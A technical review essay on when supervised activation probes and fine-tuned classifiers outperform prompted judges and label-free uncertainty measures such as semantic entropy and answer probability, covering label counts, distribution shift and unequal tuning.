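| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B through a small set of added weights | 97% |

With 500 training labels, the small fine-tuned models typically beat Jev with a plain prompt, but they were about level with Jev once it had the labels as well. The two were within two points of each other on average, leaving out one task on which fine-tuning was unstable. Šuppa and Kopčan had developed the question search on eight of the 13 tasks, including their test data, which could have inflated its results, but it also closed 72% of the gap on the five tasks they added afterwards.

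An operator can use the break-even point against a plain prompt to decide whether to collect labels. After that, the choice is between methods that all use labels, and the performance of each should be plotted against the number of labels. The fine-tuned Qwen model did best here, though it is far larger than the models used in most break-even studies.

### Labels for detecting wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on training sets of 200 to about 20,000 graded answers, then tested how well the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones on an open-ended version of MMLU. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat both a prompted judge and a method that compares several sampled answers, and the gains shrank after about 5,000.

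They also held out 2,000 graded answers for temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. This can't affect AUROC, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. So 1,000 is a fair count of the training labels behind the AUROC result. The extra labels do count for claims about calibration, though fitting a single constant shouldn't need 2,000. The models are now old, so the figure of 1,000 is mainly of historical interest.

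A supervised method that fits fewer parameters can need fewer labels. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for three directions in a model's activations, which track whether the model relies on the supplied text, whether it understands that text, and whether it is being honest. They found the honesty direction by comparing activations when the model was told to be honest with activations when it was told to lie. They used labelled answers to choose a layer for each direction and to fit the three weights that combine them.

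The experiments tested three models on three sets of questions about supplied texts, with 256, 128 and 64 labels. The main score was the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers. The scale runs from 0 for random withholding to 100 for perfect withholding.

| Labels | Wins over the best label-free method, out of nine |
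|---|---|
| 64 | 4 |
| 128 | 7 |
| 256 | 7, with one tie |

With 64 labels, Bakman and colleagues' method lost five of its nine comparisons with the best label-free method, so their results don't support their conclusion that it is still substantially stronger than the alternatives. The counts for 64 and 128 labels are the same whether the label-free method is the best one for each comparison or SAR throughout. The results better support a break-even point of around 100 labels, but even that is uncertain because the paper doesn't report how much the scores varied between draws. On one set of questions, LLaMA's score went from 57.5 with 64 labels to 63.2 with 128, then down to 59.7 with 256, which looks like noise.

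With 256 labels, the SAPLMA probe beat the best label-free method in only four of nine comparisons. The number of labels a probe needs therefore depends on the probe.

### Labels from the target setting

The most detailed comparison of probes with judges on a safety task is by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The task is to flag conversations in which a language model's output could lead to serious harm, such as medical emergencies. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 short training texts, each either high-stakes or low-stakes, and compared three kinds of detector:

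| | Probes | Fine-tuned models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B | Four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters | Six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters |
| Synthetic training texts | About 8,000 | About 8,000 | None |
| Main choices made with labels | Layer, on synthetic texts; type of probe, on development data | When to stop training, on synthetic texts | One of four prompts, on development data |

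Choosing the prompts took a substantial number of labels. The development data consisted of 1,908 labelled examples from the same sources as four of the six test sets. The prompted models are therefore zero-shot only in the sense that nobody trained them on the task. The choice of prompt mattered most for the smaller models.

The test sets contained conversations about harmful requests, uses of software tools, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Large prompted models did best overall. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models, using roughly a millionth of the computation. At 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

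The 12-point gap is less precise than it looks because the doctor–patient test set has only 86 examples. Half of them are low-stakes, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%. The AUROC comparison is also unclear because the paper gives two different means for the prompted 70B model, 0.929 and 0.970. The probe's mean was 0.916, so the prompted model's lead is either about one point or about five.

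McKenzie and colleagues then continued training the probe on examples from the development data, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. As few as 32 examples made the probe significantly better, and with more it outperformed the prompted 70B model. The synthetic texts were still useful, since a probe trained on both kinds of data beat one trained only on development examples, even when there were 256 development examples.

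A label curve for this probe would therefore depend on where the labels came from. About 8,000 synthetic labels left it behind the best judge, while far fewer labels from the target setting put it ahead. A plot used to find the break-even point shouldn't count labels from different sources on the same axis.

The comparison after this extra training isn't quite equal, because neither the fine-tuned models nor the prompts got any target examples. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the fine-tuned models would have gained more from such examples than the probes did. They also didn't fine-tune the two largest models, which were the strongest when prompted.

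### Whom do GPT-4o's labels favour?

GPT-4o labelled both the synthetic texts and the test sets. Any detector that agrees with GPT-4o therefore gets a higher score, whether or not GPT-4o is right.

GPT-4o's labels most obviously favor the probes and the fine-tuned models, which could learn from 8,000 examples how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes". A prompted model had only a short instruction, and choosing one of four prompts conveys at most two bits of information about how GPT-4o labels. If this were the only bias, the prompted models' win would be more impressive, and the probe's gain from target examples would be less impressive, because part of it could come from learning GPT-4o's threshold for "high-stakes".

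But GPT-4o produced the test labels by following a prompt much like the ones the judges received, so the judges were in effect repeating the labelling procedure with a different model. This favours prompted models, especially any that interpret the instruction as GPT-4o does. The experiment can't show which bias is larger.

Human checks suggest that neither bias is overwhelming. The researchers labelled about 20 examples from each test set and agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, compared with 78% agreement between two people. Agreement was lower on the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% between people. The test sets left out cases that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, so all the detectors would probably do worse on real conversations. Having people label a few hundred test examples, including ambiguous ones, would show whether the ranking depends on using GPT-4o's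 labels.

### What a label curve leaves out

A curve shows how many labels were used, but not how good they are. Labels may also follow a convention that their names don't reveal. In one dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan used, annotators applied "Incitement to Violence" to posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. A supervised method can learn such a convention from examples and will score higher for doing so. An operator who wants to find literal incitement might still prefer Jev.

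Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to unstated conventions. Their own test only partly supports this explanation. Adding sentences that stated the conventions raised scores by 2.5 points on average, while fully rewriting the questions raised them by 14.4 points. Where an unstated convention is the problem, writing it down may replace many labels. OpenAI's policy-reading classifier is based on the same idea.

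The total number of labels can also hide a shortage of examples from rare classes. If 1% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains two wrong answers on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. On CLINC150, 100 labels left 50 of the 150 classes without an example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. *Cheap Learning* (2024) found that GPT-2 and DistilBERT learned to recognise abusive text faster from balanced training sets.

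But balancing a sample takes extra labelling, as with the malicious command sequences. Half of the probe's 32 target examples were high-stakes. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, someone would have to check about 1,600 conversations to find those 16. For rare events, a curve should show both the number of positive examples and the number of cases someone had to check to find them.

Choosing which examples to label can reduce the labeling work. In *LabelBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a partly trained model to select which images people should label next. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of labels needed to less than a quarter of what random sampling required. A curve based on random samples may therefore put the break-even point too high for an operator who can choose what to label, regardless of what each label costs.

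For some tasks, nobody can supply correct labels. Researchers can then train a probe on synthetic examples or on an easier task, as McKenzie and colleagues did before adding target examples. They suggest that the probe's score at that stage indicates how well probes might detect dangerous behaviour for which real examples are scarce. But they needed labelled test sets to measure that score. Without labels for the target task, a researcher can't plot the probe's curve or the judge's horizontal line, and has to assume that results from tasks with labels apply to it.

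## Does the supervised lead survive new data? The case of uncertainty estimation

Where labels exist, researchers can test how well a probe works on new data by training it on one set of questions and testing it on another. They have done this in detail for uncertainty estimation, which is what the three detectors that scored "Sydney" do. A probe often beats label-free methods on questions like those it was trained on, but on other questions it often loses to the label-free method that needs the least compute. The evidence for these losses comes from short answers.

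### Semantic entropy and its probes

The answer probability described earlier has a weakness besides popular mistakes. It can be low just because the model could phrase the same answer in several ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" share the probability between them, so each one's probability understates the model's confidence in the answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings:

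1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Find the probability P(c) of each group c, either by adding up the probabilities of its answers or simply by taking its share of the ten.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

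For the capital of Australia, using shares of the ten answers, this gives:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean Canberra | 0 |
| Six mean Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne | 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | ln 10 = 2.30 |
| All mean Sydney | 0 |

The answers in the last row are all wrong, yet they get the lowest possible score. Semantic entropy can catch only errors that vary from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the same Oxford researchers, lists false facts learned in training among the errors that semantic entropy will miss. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When asked for the launch date of a television service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method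 put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as uncertain.

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024). They computed semantic entropy for each training question and split the values into high and low at the threshold that minimized variation within the two groups. Then they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to predict each question's group. An ordinary correctness probe has the same form but learns from answers marked right or wrong.

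Fitting a semantic entropy probe is therefore unsupervised, but Kossen and colleagues chose the layers for both kinds of probe by in-distribution AUROC. If that AUROC measured how well the probes detected wrong answers, choosing the layers required correctness labels.

### What the 2024 papers compared

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, web searches and school mathematics. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations was:

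| Method | Correctness labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) with examples in the prompt | Up to 20 | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | None | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's final hidden state | 400 per set of questions | 0.687 |

The classifier did worse still when it was trained on one of the other four sets. But semantic entropy was ahead even when the training and test questions came from the same set, so new data doesn't explain most of its lead. The classifier may simply have been weak. It had only 400 labels to fit a weight for each of several thousand activations, all from the last layer.

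The ranking has not held up well on newer models. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which extends semantic entropy, tested the same kinds of baseline on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. On the 8B Llama model, semantic entropy averaged 0.63 and the trained classifier 0.66. On the 70B Llama model, semantic entropy averaged 0.78 and the classifier 0.68. P(True) with examples in the prompt beat semantic entropy on three of the four models.

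Kossen and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on new data, because their two kinds of probe had the same form and the same number of training examples (1,000 or 2,000). When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average difference between the probes was less than 3 points of AUROC in either direction. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the others, semantic entropy probes led by 2.2 to 10.5 points, depending on the model. Neither kind matched the methods that sample ten answers.

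All four datasets consisted of questions with factual answers, so this was a fairly mild change. It also compared two kinds of probe with each other, but a developer would want to know whether either is better than no probe.

In-distribution results favor the correctness probe. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, each split into training, validation and test portions. On question answering, the SAPLMA probe beat length-adjusted answer probability by 5 to 14 AUROC points and semantic entropy by 10 to 22 across four models. Semantic entropy probes were level with SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B but 16 points behind on Qwen3-8B, so the rough tie that Kossen and colleagues found in-distribution depends on the model.

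### ProbeDrift

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a set of tests called ProbeDrift to measure how quickly the probes' lead disappears. They trained more than 2,000 probes, nearly all of them on 1,800 answers. In each comparison they kept the test questions the same and changed where the training answers came from. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the five training sets were:

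| Degree of shift | Training answers |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1,800 from TriviaQA |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine other datasets, both questions and summaries |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 from SamSum, which has summaries of chats |

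The main experiment compared seven versions of trained probes and four hybrids, which combine a probe with answer probability. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Answers averaged about two words in three of the test sets and about 37 words in the other three.

They computed answer probability as the probability of the whole answer, without adjusting for length. To measure correctness, they mainly used AlignScore, a program that rates from 0 to 1 how well an answer agrees with a reference answer. AUROC only works when each answer is marked right or wrong, so they used the prediction–rejection ratio instead, as Bakman and colleagues did.

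To calculate it, withhold the most uncertain answer, then the next most uncertain, and so on, and record the average correctness of the answers that remain. The area under this curve (AUC) shows how well the detector chose what to withhold. The ratio compares it with the areas for a random order and for a perfect one:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{detector}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

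Suppose there are two right answers and two wrong ones, and a detector ranks them, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. The accuracy of the remaining answers is:

| Answers withheld | Perfect order | This detector | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 79.2% | 66.7% | 50% |

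The ratio is (66.7 − 50) / (79.2 − 50), or 0.57. On this scale, a perfect detector scores 1 instead of 100, and a detector that tends to withhold the right answers scores below 0.

### Short answers: the probe loses its lead

On the three test sets with short answers, SAPLMA probes and answer probability had these average ratios:

| Training data | Llama, middle-layer probe | Llama, last-layer probe | Gemma, middle-layer probe |
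|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Answer probability, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On Llama, the middle-layer probe leads by 0.06 in-distribution and trails by at least 0.11 everywhere else. On Gemma it trails even in-distribution.

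Answer probability stays at 0.57 because it uses no training data and the test questions are the same in every row. But it works better on some questions than others. Its ratio on Llama was 0.69 for TriviaQA and 0.45 for CoQA, whose questions come from conversations about a passage.

The rows are also not strictly ordered by difficulty. Training on medical questions gave worse results on these tests than training on summaries, although answering medical questions is the same task as the tests. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift mix several differences, including the variety of the training data, the subject and the answer length.

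The hybrid HUQ-SATMD was the only probe or hybrid to beat answer probability on short answers after a shift, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 on Llama in the leave-one-out test. That 0.02 lead is too small to mean much, since each result comes from a single training run. Five repeats of the leave-one-out test with the middle-layer probe, on fewer datasets, had a standard deviation of 0.03. On Gemma, HUQ-SATMD lost to answer probability, 0.59 to 0.64, and its score on Llama fell to −0.14 when it was trained on medical questions.

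The repeated runs also suggest that the table slightly overstates the performance of the middle-layer probe. On the smaller group of datasets, its ratio was 0.36 in the original leave-one-out run but averaged 0.31 over five runs. After training on a different task, the corresponding figures were 0.30 and 0.22.

Answer probability also had an advantage, because Stacey and colleagues used test labels to choose it as their main baseline. Of the nine label-free methods they tried, it did best on the short-answer test sets, averaged over the two models. The choice barely affects the conclusion, because seven of the other eight methods also beat the probe's best result on shifted data, 0.46. Those seven scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on Llama, with semantic entropy at 0.51. The exception was length-adjusted answer probability, at 0.45. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the adjustment cut the ratio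 from 0.58 to 0.20, so a developer without labels who happened to pick that version would have done much worse.

### Long answers: nothing transfers well

The results are quite different for long answers. Answer probability scored −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma, no better than chance, and none of the other label-free methods averaged more than 0.10. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on both models in-distribution, but after a distribution shift it scored between 0.03 and 0.12 on Llama and between −0.05 and 0.10 on Gemma.

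Answer probability therefore beats probes on new data only when answers are short. On long answers, many of the probes tested on new data are nominally ahead, but this is weak evidence in their favor because answer probability doesn't work there. An operator whose model writes paragraphs can't solve the problem of new data by switching to answer probability.

The probes' failure on long answers depends partly on how those answers are graded. Stacey and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the answers to PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and used those grades for both training and testing. The probe then scored 0.69 in-distribution, 0.31 in the leave-one-out test and 0.46 after training on summaries. When AlignScore supplied the grades for both training and testing, the probe scored 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19. If the GPT-5 grades are the better measure, probes carry over to new long answers moderately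 well. However, this is only one dataset, and flaws in either set of grades could distort the result.

The choice of marker matters less for short answers. On Llama, the probe's leave-one-out ratio was 0.49 by word overlap with the reference and 0.48 by exact match, compared with 0.63 and 0.69 for answer probability. With GPT-5 as the marker, the probe's ratio was 0.55, and the probe kept more of its in-distribution score under every kind of shift. The paper doesn't give answer probability's ratio under GPT-5, so we can't tell which of the two would lead with that marker.

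### Why the probes stop working

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes trained on each dataset separately could still predict correctness there, so a model's activations do contain information about correctness on the new questions. But the pattern in the activations that goes with being right changes from one dataset to another.

They showed this with a simple regression that predicts correctness from two combinations of activations. When they fitted it to TriviaQA, its predictions had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.60 on the training answers and 0.54 on new TriviaQA answers. When they fitted it to summaries, the correlation was 0.55 on the summaries but only 0.27 on TriviaQA and −0.09 on PubMedQA. The regression fitted the training data about as well in both cases, so a developer could not have foreseen the drop from the training results.

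Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes learn cues that are useful in only one dataset, such as a subject on which the model happens to be accurate. They argue that semantic entropy is easier to predict on new data because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. However, their probes predicted semantic entropy unusually well on biomedical questions, probably because many of those have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for variety. A probe that only recognised yes-or-no questions would do well on that dataset, but this would not help it elsewhere. ProbeDrift didn't include semantic entropy probes, so nobody has yet tested them across its larger shifts.

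### How a single test can mislead

Each row below is a fair experiment that a paper could have reported by itself. All four come from Stacey and colleagues' results for the same kind of probe on Llama.

| Test questions | Training data | Middle-layer probe | Answer probability | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.69 | Probes are better |
| SciQ | Nine other datasets | 0.57 | 0.58 | Probes transfer well and match the baseline |
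| CoQA | Medical questions | 0.03 | 0.45 | Probes are useless on new data |
| PubMedQA | Summaries | 0.19 | −0.01 | Probes are better even on a new task |

Probes that tie on an in-distribution test can also differ widely out of distribution. Uhead, a more elaborate probe that reads attention patterns, tied with the middle-layer SAPLMA probe at 0.63 on short answers from Llama, so in-distribution validation data would not have helped a developer choose between them. After training on summaries, the two-layer version of Uhead scored −0.27 and SAPLMA scored 0.35.

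One test on shifted data is not enough to show whether a supervised method holds up on new data. SATMD, which measures how far an answer's activations lie from those of the training answers, scored 0.30 in-distribution and 0.35 in the leave-one-out test, which suggests that it loses nothing on new data. But when trained only on medical questions, it scored −0.15.

The leave-one-out test is the mildest of the four shifts because it trains on nine varied datasets, some of which are likely to resemble the test questions. The test is a reasonable guide for a developer who has collected labels from many sources, but a poor one for a developer with labels from a single source.

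### What earlier papers had tested

Papers on probes had reached conflicting conclusions about new data, and Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 of them, published from 2024 onwards, to find out why. Three had no shifted test. No two of the other 13 used the same combination of datasets. The researchers report the following gaps among the 13:

- 54% tested only one kind of shift. This figure may be a slip, because the paper's own table marks six of the 13, or 46%.
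- 61% had no strong supervised baseline, meaning a probe on a layer other than the first or last.
- 46% had no strong unsupervised baseline, meaning one based on the model's token probabilities.

Seven of the 13 papers in their table presented a method that beat all its baselines on shifted data, but none of the seven included both kinds of strong baseline. Only the paper on semantic entropy probes included both, and its method did not beat all its baselines.

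A paper can reasonably omit a baseline that would be easy to beat. McKenzie and colleagues' work on high-stakes conversations, which the survey includes, had no baseline based on token probabilities, but the probability of a reply is a poor indicator of whether the conversation concerns a medical emergency. The omission matters more in papers about wrong answers, where token probabilities are an obvious alternative. Kapoor and colleagues' study of graded answers, the source of the break-even point of about 1,000 labels, lacked both kinds of baseline by the survey's definition. Their figure may therefore be too low for an operator who could use answer probability instead, and it provides no evidence about labels from a different source.

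### Can a better probe keep its lead?

Defenders of probes can reply that many of the failures came from poor design, most clearly in the choice of layer. Across six models, middle-layer probes scored slightly higher than last-layer probes in-distribution (0.59 versus 0.55), but much higher after training on a different task (0.20 versus 0.05). Averaging the activations over all the words of the answer, instead of using only the last word, made almost no difference in-distribution but raised the score after a change of task from 0.08 to 0.20. More complicated classifiers didn't help.

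These improvements are real and require nothing extra, but they are not enough, because the middle-layer probe in the main comparison already had both. On Qwen-2.5-3B, later layers worked better than the middle one, and finding the best layer for new data requires labels from that data.

Adding more labels from a source other than the test data helped little. When the number of training answers quadrupled from 1,800 to 7,200, the middle-layer probe's score rose from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out test and from 0.30 to 0.32 after a change of task. When the number only doubled, the score after a change of task fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

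Improving the training labels is a more promising response. On short answers, training on GPT-5 grades instead of AlignScore scores raised the leave-one-out ratio from 0.52 to 0.56, with AlignScore still used for evaluation.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each name, date and citation in long answers as supported or not. They then trained probes on about 25,000 annotated outputs. On medical questions left out of training, a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for length-adjusted token probability.

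Those medical questions covered a new subject, but the format and labelling procedure were the same as in training. When Obeso and colleagues changed the format, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. A developer who doesn't know what length of answer to expect is therefore better off labelling long ones.

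Stacey and colleagues ran the published 8B version of these probes on their own tests and got average ratios of 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. They treated each whole answer as a single item, although the probes were built to judge individual names and dates. The probes scored only 0.37 even on TriviaQA, which supplied some of their training data, so much of the failure may come from the difference in what the two groups asked the probes to detect. The original results are still encouraging for an operator who wants to highlight invented names, but someone who wants one score for a whole paragraph can't rely on them.

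### Falling back on answer probability

Another reply accepts that probes fail on unfamiliar data and tries to notice when that is happening. Stacey and colleagues' method, Hybrid Back-Off, measures how far a new answer's activations lie from the training answers. Let R be the approximate share of training answers that lie closer to the centre of the training data than the new one does. The weight on answer probability is

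$$w = \min(1,\; R + 0.5)$$

and the probe gets the rest. If R is 0.2, answer probability gets 70% of the weight. If R is 0.5 or more, it gets all of it.

On short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 in-distribution and 0.61 in the leave-one-out test, ahead of both the probe and answer probability. On the three larger shifts it scored 0.57, the same as answer probability, because it had stopped using the probe. On Gemma it scored 0.67 in-distribution but 0.61 in the leave-one-out test, below the 0.64 for answer probability.

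The researchers had used SciQ to choose between two versions of the method. Excluding SciQ lowers the method's leave-one-out score on Llama to 0.59, compared with 0.57 for answer probability. The method therefore protects a developer from the worst failures on short answers, but offers little improvement over answer probability on new data.

It also needs a sound method to fall back on. On long answers it scored 0.20 in-distribution on Llama, below the probe's 0.32, because it gave weight to a signal that was no better than chance. And it ranks each answer against the whole test set, so an operator scoring answers one at a time would need a stored set of earlier scores for comparison.

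### When the operator has target data

Many operators can label answers from their own users, so the in-distribution column is the relevant one for them. How much those labels help depends heavily on answer length. On short answers, the best trained probe with 1,800 target labels beat answer probability by 0.06 on Llama and 0.02 on Gemma, which may not justify the work of labelling. On long answers, the same number of labels raised the ratio from chance to 0.32.

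Stacey and colleagues trained each probe either entirely on the target dataset or entirely on others, so their results don't show how many target labels supervised probes would need to regain their lead. If detecting wrong answers is like detecting high-stakes conversations, which McKenzie and colleagues studied, an operator could train a probe on other datasets and then adjust it with a few dozen target labels. That is a guess, because the two studies differ in both the task and the kind of label.

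Target data can also go out of date. If a company labels 1,800 answers in spring and its users are asking about a new product by autumn, its original test will not show how well the probe works on the new questions. Semantic entropy and answer probability have no fitted weights that could become outdated, but an alarm threshold set on the spring answers could still be wrong for the new ones.

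## How much does unequal tuning change the result?

A developer who tries more versions of a probe or a prompt will usually report a higher score, for two reasons. First, one version may score highest by luck, as with the fifty equally good detectors described earlier. Scoring the chosen version on fresh test data removes this advantage. Second, some versions are better than others, and a developer who tries more of them is more likely to find a good one. This advantage remains on fresh test data, so if the rival method's developer tried only one version, the lead may come from the extra search rather than the method.

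### Luck and search in numbers

Suppose a developer tries fifty versions of a probe that are all equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and the validation set measures each one with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will average

$$0.80 + 0.01 \times 2.249 \approx 0.822$$

where 2.249 is the expected maximum of fifty draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner therefore looks about 0.022 better than it is. This excess grows slowly with the number of versions. The multiplier is 1.54 for ten versions, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

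Now suppose the versions differ in quality, with true AUROCs that still average 0.80 but have a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.01²), or about 0.022. Real differences in quality account for four fifths of the variance in these scores and, on average, four fifths of the winner's lead.

| | Fifty equally good versions | Fifty versions of different quality |
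|---|---|---|
| Average true AUROC | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner's score on validation data | 0.822 | 0.850 |
| Winner's score on fresh test data | 0.800 | 0.840 |
| Excess due to luck | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Gain due to search | 0 | 0.040 |

If a judge's developer wrote only one prompt, the judge would score four points lower than this probe on a perfectly clean test set, even if its possible prompts were just as good on average. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* found the same pattern in real experiments: when validation and test scores are correlated, training more models raises the expected test score of the chosen model.

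For ordinary settings, search seems to matter more than luck. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms that learn control tasks. In 92% of cases, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Excluding outlying settings lowered this to 83%. The role of luck also grew little when Fregonara and colleagues repeated one experiment with more data and 100 settings per run instead of 30. The same setting scored best on both validation and test data in 53% of runs, compared with 57% before.

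### The best run can mislead

In the 2010s, language processing researchers often trained a network many times, kept the run with the best validation score and compared its test score with a competing network's. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, tested this practice by comparing a network with itself. For each of seven tasks, such as finding names in news articles, they trained 100,000 copies that differed only in their random seeds and divided them into groups of fifty. They then made 1,000 comparisons per task, each time taking the copy with the best validation score from each of two groups and running a standard significance test on the two test scores.

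Both groups came from the same network, so a sound procedure would find a significant difference about 5% of the time. This procedure found one in 9% to 29% of comparisons, depending on the task. On one task, the two winners' scores differed by as much as 8 points.

The significance test correctly measures whether one trained copy is better than another, and often one was. The mistake is to conclude from this that one approach is better than another. Validation scores were a poor guide to which copies were good, since their correlation with test scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.42. Even with a hundred copies per group, the test still found a difference in 21% of comparisons on English names. When Reimers and Gurevych compared the average test scores of 25 copies from each side, the rate fell to about 5% on every task.

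Averaging over seeds deals with luck, but it can't make up for one developer having searched more settings than another.

### Expected performance by number of trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. Researchers can calculate this curve from trials they have already run, provided they chose the settings at random. Let F(v) be the share of trials that scored v or less, and F(v⁻) the share that scored less than v. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n are, so its expected value is

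$$E_n = \sum_v v\,\left[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\right]$$

Suppose a probe scores 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82 with four different settings, and a judge with one hand-written prompt scores 0.78. If settings are drawn at random with replacement, the probe's expected best score is 0.760 after one draw, 0.785 after two and 0.805 after four. A paper that reported only 0.82 would not show that the probe needs at least two draws for its expected best score to exceed the judge's.

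The value for four settings is below 0.82 because the formula lets the same setting come up more than once. Its estimates therefore tend to be too low when n is close to the number of trials run. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) critiques the formula but agrees that small and large tuning budgets can lead to opposite conclusions. The curve also uses validation scores, so luck inflates it, and the chosen version still needs to be tested on fresh data.

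In one of the original examples, a simple logistic regression classified the sentiment of sentences better than a neural network when researchers tried fewer than about ten settings of each, but the network did better with more. In another, Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words and measured the tuning budget in hours. One was best with less than two hours, another with between about six hours and a day, and the third with ten days. The models are obsolete, but the ranking of any two methods can change with the budget if they respond differently to tuning.

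The number of tuning trials needed depends on whether the goal is to find a good setting or to rank the algorithms. In *JumpStart*'s continuous-control tasks, scores levelled off before the ranking settled, so a search long enough for the first goal could be too short for the second. In its discrete-control tasks, the ranking usually settled within 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept improving. *JumpStart* suggests 25 to 50 trials as a compromise, compared with the 200 in its full searches.

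### Optimizers

The best measurements of the effect of unequal tuning come from studies of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. Researchers can change the optimizer while keeping the model and the data the same, which they can't do when they compare a probe with a judge. Most developers of language models have used an optimizer called AdamW, and researchers often claim that alternatives train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

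Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. For each optimizer they:

1. started from settings like those in its original paper;
2. took one setting, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and tried every value on a grid;
3. kept the best value if it reduced the model's prediction error by more than a small threshold;
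4. went on to the next setting, and repeated the process until no change helped.

A speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW would need 1.4 times as much training text to reach the same error.

Most of the rivals' claimed advantage over AdamW disappeared. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had used a weak baseline. In one popular recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup claimed for most of the rivals. The paper on an optimizer called Soap had tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen, Hall and colleagues measured.

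Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both would have put at least one at a disadvantage.

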